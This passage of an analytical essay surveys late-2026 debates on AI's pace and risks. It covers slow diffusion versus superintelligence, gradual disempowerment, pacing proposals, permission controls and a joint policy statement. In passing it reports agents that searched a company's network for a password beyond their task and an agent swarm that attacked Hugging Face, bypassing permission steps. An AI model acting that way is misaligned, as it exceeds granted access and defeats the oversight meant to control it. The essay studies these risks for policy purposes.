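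The warning does apply to some mixtures. Nobody can consistently believe that slow institutions will hold back AI's effects until 2050 and that a superintelligence will override those institutions in 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat their arguments as separable only for readers who accept some basic premises, including that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. A reader who rejects that premise cannot simply adopt their confidence about control, because methods that work on moderately capable systems might fail on far more capable ones.

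Being unsure which view is right is different from combining them. A minister can consistently give one view a 70 percent chance and the other 30 percent, and would then have good reason to look for policies that work tolerably well in either case.

### Language models as social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the two camps focus too narrowly on how fast AI will have effects and whether it will have dangerous goals of its own. With the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, he has proposed treating language models as cultural and social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, builds on the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. Simon argued that people can process very little information themselves, so they rely on outside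 arrangements to process much of it for them.

One position between the two compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which make complex information usable by simplifying it. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can use less of it without knowing anything about the harvest, because the market has reduced many facts to one number. A bureaucracy reduces a family's circumstances to entries on a form, which an official can act on. A language model does something similar with written culture, so someone who asks it for a letter of complaint benefits from countless earlier letters without having read them. All these simplifications leave things out, such as a family's problem that fits no box on the form. On this view, people should ask what language models leave out, and who gains or loses power when others start to rely on them.

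Shalizi also puts the singularity in the past. He wrote in a 2010 essay, which Farrell quotes at length, "The Singularity has happened; we call it 'the industrial revolution'". It brought rapid and unpredictable technical growth, a disorienting change in how people lived, and vast information-processing systems that were indifferent to individuals. Shalizi thought it was over by the end of 1918. Farrell drops that date and describes a "Slow Singularity" that is still going on, with electrification, computers and AI as successive stages. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that diffusion is slow, but stresses that new technology requires social changes and that people fight over who will benefit. A hospital may take years to adopt a working tool because its doctors and managers disagree about who should have the final say.

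Shalizi's history covers two of Bostrom's three meanings of "singularity": extremely fast technical change and unpredictability. It leaves out the third, superintelligence, so it does not address Good's argument.

The comparison with markets also fits chatbots better than agents. Prices coordinate what people do, but agents act themselves, and some have searched a company's network for a password because their task was impossible. To predict what the agents at Hugging Face would do next, investigators needed to know what the agents were trying to achieve. Models that practise on problems with checkable answers can also produce proofs nobody had written down, so they do more than summarise existing culture. Farrell's approach is therefore most useful for questions about AI companions, schools and public debate. Even there it offers few predictions so far, and Farrell says the social sciences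 are nowhere near ready for the job.

### Losing influence without an explosion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. The danger the paper describes does not require an intelligence explosion or an AI that tries to seize power.

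Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that keeps its staff while competitors switch to cheaper AI may go bankrupt. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, and little from wages, has more reason to please those companies. Similarly, a state that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' consent than one that must tax their pay. The AI companies can also spend some of their profits lobbying for laws that speed up the change.

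*Three AI Futures*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, warns of a related "automation singularity", in which people end up subject to uncaring machines even though nobody has built artificial general intelligence. It takes its stages of automation from a book by S.M. Sohn, who expects AI to progress from assisting workers to running companies and then governments, and regards this as a utopia. The article argues that something worse has begun, citing examples such as automated customer service that allows only a few transactions and has no way to request an exception. Customers lose influence this way, which matters little if they can switch to another company but more if the service belongs to a tax office.

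The best objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people keep their bargaining power as long as they are indispensable, even if they do only a little of the work. If AI did 80 percent of every job but no job could be finished without the human part, a general strike would still stop all production. On this reasoning, workers would keep much of their power until AI could do nearly everything. Voters could also tax the owners of AI long before then.

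However, a government might become less dependent on its citizens by automating only the tax office, the police and the army. How much influence people keep therefore depends on which jobs AI takes over as well as how many. This is a strong reason to keep people in charge of coercion and public decisions even where a machine would be cheaper.

### Smith's many local singularities

In November 2026, Noah Smith argued that steady progress may matter as much as an intelligence explosion. He doubted that people could tell an explosion from the progress of the past three years. He had written in his preface to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" with or without an explosion in 2027.

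Smith thinks that even smooth technical progress would change the economy abruptly. A technology is not worth adopting in a given industry until it is useful enough. Once it is, productivity there grows very fast for a short time and then settles down. He cites research that found this pattern in electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls these bursts "little local Singularities".

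Reliability can create such a threshold. Suppose an agent saves a company $100 each time it does a task, but each failure costs $1,000. If it fails with probability $p$, the company gains on average

$$100 - 1000p$$

dollars per task. At a failure rate of 12 percent the company loses $20 per task, and at 8 percent it gains $20. A modest improvement in the agent can therefore take it from useless to worth using everywhere in that line of work.

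Whether the whole economy changes abruptly depends on how far apart the thresholds are. If an economy had 100 industries of equal size, and each became 20 percent more productive within two years of crossing its threshold, four crossings a year would raise national output by about 0.8 percent a year, and ten would raise it by about 2 percent. Workers in an affected industry would have two years to adjust in either case, but nothing dramatic would appear in national statistics.

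Mathematics may be one of the first such industries. Smith notes in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026) that few people expected AI to disrupt mathematics before truck driving. An AI model had just disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian Conjecture, while employment in long-distance trucking was slightly higher than it had been ten years earlier.

The same article contains the best evidence against Smith's later argument. By then he considered AI smarter than people, but he found that most people lived much as before, employment had not been significantly disrupted, and productivity growth was not exceptional. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, while others suspect that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that electrification transformed individual factories quickly but took decades to spread to the rest. Smith's account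 is compatible with theirs for the economy as a whole, but he also warns that slow change in national averages can hide sudden losses for particular groups of workers.

Smith's claim that an explosion might be indistinguishable from steady progress is less convincing. If four industries a year cross their thresholds, displaced workers can move to the other ninety or so. An explosion that pushed AI past half of the thresholds in one year would leave many workers with nowhere obvious to go, and governments would have to help them all at once.

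### Preparing for harms nobody foresees

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because they think nobody can predict AI's social effects well. In their guide, they say policymakers should react quickly to surprises instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction" or trying to prevent all harm. They originally proposed resilience mainly for catastrophic risks, but now think it also matters for more diffuse harms, such as those from flattering chatbots.

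A hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer whether a criminal, an AI agent or a storm has shut down its computers, so nobody has to forecast the cause. But resilience works best when harms start small, because people can then notice them and learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want better measurement of present-day AI. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields.

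A complementary policy is to restrict what agents may do and what they know. Luuk argues that these restrictions protect people better than limits on intelligence alone, at any level of AI ability. In his simulations of digital work with 100 steps, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as a regular one. When 10 of those steps also required slow authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast.

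Making agents wait for permission reduces a faster agent's advantage, because the wait takes up a larger share of its time. Suppose one agent needs 100 days for a project and another needs 10. If both must also wait 10 days for permission, the totals are 110 and 20 days, and the faster agent's advantage falls from 10 times to 5.5. But a permission step slows only agents that cannot get around it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait for permission.

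### Buying time

Unlike resilience, which has to work at whatever speed AI improves, pacing tries to change that speed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

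Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one at Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

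Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. In 2023 he had opposed slowing down because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compared studying the dangers in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the relevant faults. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he wants companies to use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment, study models' internal workings, and improve tests.

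Smith replies that if an explosion is possible, pacing only postpones it. Suppose it would happen after $T$ years at full speed and companies slow progress to a fraction $s$ of that speed. The time gained is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)$$

Halving the speed of AI progress would double the time left before an intelligence explosion. Smith's examples are an explosion in 2030 instead of 2028, or in 2037 instead of 2032. He also thinks that once an explosion began, AI systems would take over alignment research and decide what their own goals should be.

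Amodei and Smith disagree more about how useful the extra time from pacing would be than about how much there would be. Amodei thinks that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Smith is right that human researchers could not keep up with an explosion. But people would train the systems that started it, and if those systems did alignment research honestly, the result might be much better. Having two more years to make them honest would be better than having none, but nobody has shown that it would be enough.

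Smith's reply is also weaker against a limit on the feedback loop itself. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) and its longer Chinese version, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Amodei suggested in November that companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. In the simple growth model, $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date only because each doubling takes less time than the last. With a 90-day wait, about four generations a year could contribute to research. If each at most doubled $A$, then $A$ could grow at most 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but not an explosion.

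This calculation assumes that no single generation brings a much larger gain and that older models cannot continue the work quickly during the wait. It also assumes that every leading company complies, which is the hardest condition to meet.

### What companies and governments had done by December 2026

Other companies' leaders welcomed Amodei's September proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

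The governments later took smaller steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, although the Associated Press described the accord as a way for companies to "self-police". Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

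On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns. UA.News puts the delay at six weeks or more and says that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving abilities to safety work, with over a hundred more employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued. Six weeks is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, and the delay did not bind any competitor.

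Amodei therefore asked for a federal law. He proposed risk assessments before both training and release, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of self-improvement and on the pace of the most capable models. UA.News reports that he prefers to tie the limits on the most capable models to safeguards, so that a company could not train or use a model above a certain level of ability without adequate protection.

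Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would raise the cap in stages, showing before each increase that they had safeguards for the next level. Altman and Brockman did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Authorities may also treat a voluntary slowdown as a cartel if competitors agree to do less, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether coordination would be lawful. Some people distrust the motives on both sides. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that protect it from competitors. Jensen Huang sees no need to slow down, but he runs Nvidia, a chip company that earns more when others train more models.

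People who expect danger soon consider these measures too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### The cost of choosing the wrong policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that drastic measures would make things worse if AI is a normal technology. For example, if governments allowed only a few licensed companies to develop advanced AI, those companies would face less competition, and a fault in one of their models could affect nearly everyone. Fewer outsiders could study the technology or use it for defence. Problems that AI shares with earlier technologies, such as inequality, might then become worse.

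People who favour such measures reply that governments can later lift restrictions that prove unnecessary, whereas people who lose control of a superintelligence may never get it back. Zvi considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could pass a point of no return in 2027.

| | AI is a normal technology | Superintelligence is close |
|---|---|---|
| **Resilience without limits on development** | People get the benefits early and deal with harms as they appear | Preparations may fail, and the loss may be permanent |
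| **Drastic limits on development** | Benefits come late and power is concentrated in a few hands, perhaps for no gain in safety | People gain time and may avoid a permanent loss, if the limits hold |

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the chance that superintelligence is close, $L$ the loss if people are unprepared for it, and $r$ the share of that expected loss that drastic limits would prevent. If the limits cost $C$ in either world, they are worth having when

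$$p\,r\,L > C$$

If the loss from superintelligence would be 100 times the cost of limits on AI, and the limits would prevent half of that loss, they are worth having when the probability of superintelligence, $p$, is above 2 percent. If they would prevent only a twentieth of it, because other countries ignore them, $p$ has to be above 20 percent. How well the limits would work therefore matters as much as how likely superintelligence is.

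The argument from irreversible loss needs limits, because treating a permanent loss as infinitely bad would justify any measure against any danger, however unlikely. Drastic measures can also do permanent harm. A government that gained sole control of advanced AI might never give it up, and people can die while a cure is delayed. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it.

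Pacing falls between the approaches in the table. It has fewer downsides than drastic limits if AI is normal technology, but may prevent less harm if superintelligence is close. Its best-supported measures are those that would help in either case, such as independent evaluators, because governments can adopt them without deciding which view is right.

### What both camps agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the forecasters behind AI 2027: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the statement grew out of a workshop where participants tried but failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

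The AI 2027 forecasters agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, though the forecasters expect it to stop being normal somewhat earlier, particularly if the transition is long. They defined strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed such systems within ten years, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful, but they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

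Both camps thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They also said they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The AI systems of late 2026 are uneven in much the same way. Both camps agreed that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029, but this already looks doubtful in mathematics. They also expected AI not to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, but OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. The period before strong AGI may therefore be less normal than either camp expected.

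Their policy recommendations do not depend on those forecasts:

- Researchers should keep working on alignment, but people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other means of controlling it.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.
- Leading developers should have to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during training and at the end of it, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
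- Governments should employ people with the technical knowledge to follow AI and test models, especially where national security is involved.
- Governments should help useful AI products spread, partly so that defenders can use them against cyberattacks.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and information about new abilities, safety methods and incidents should reach the public quickly.

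The last recommendation conflicts most with current practice, since Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence, saying it would help competitors go faster. According to Asterisk, both camps think secrecy would be dangerous however transformative AI turns out to be, because it would hinder oversight and coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt that self-improvement will cause an explosion, but they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.
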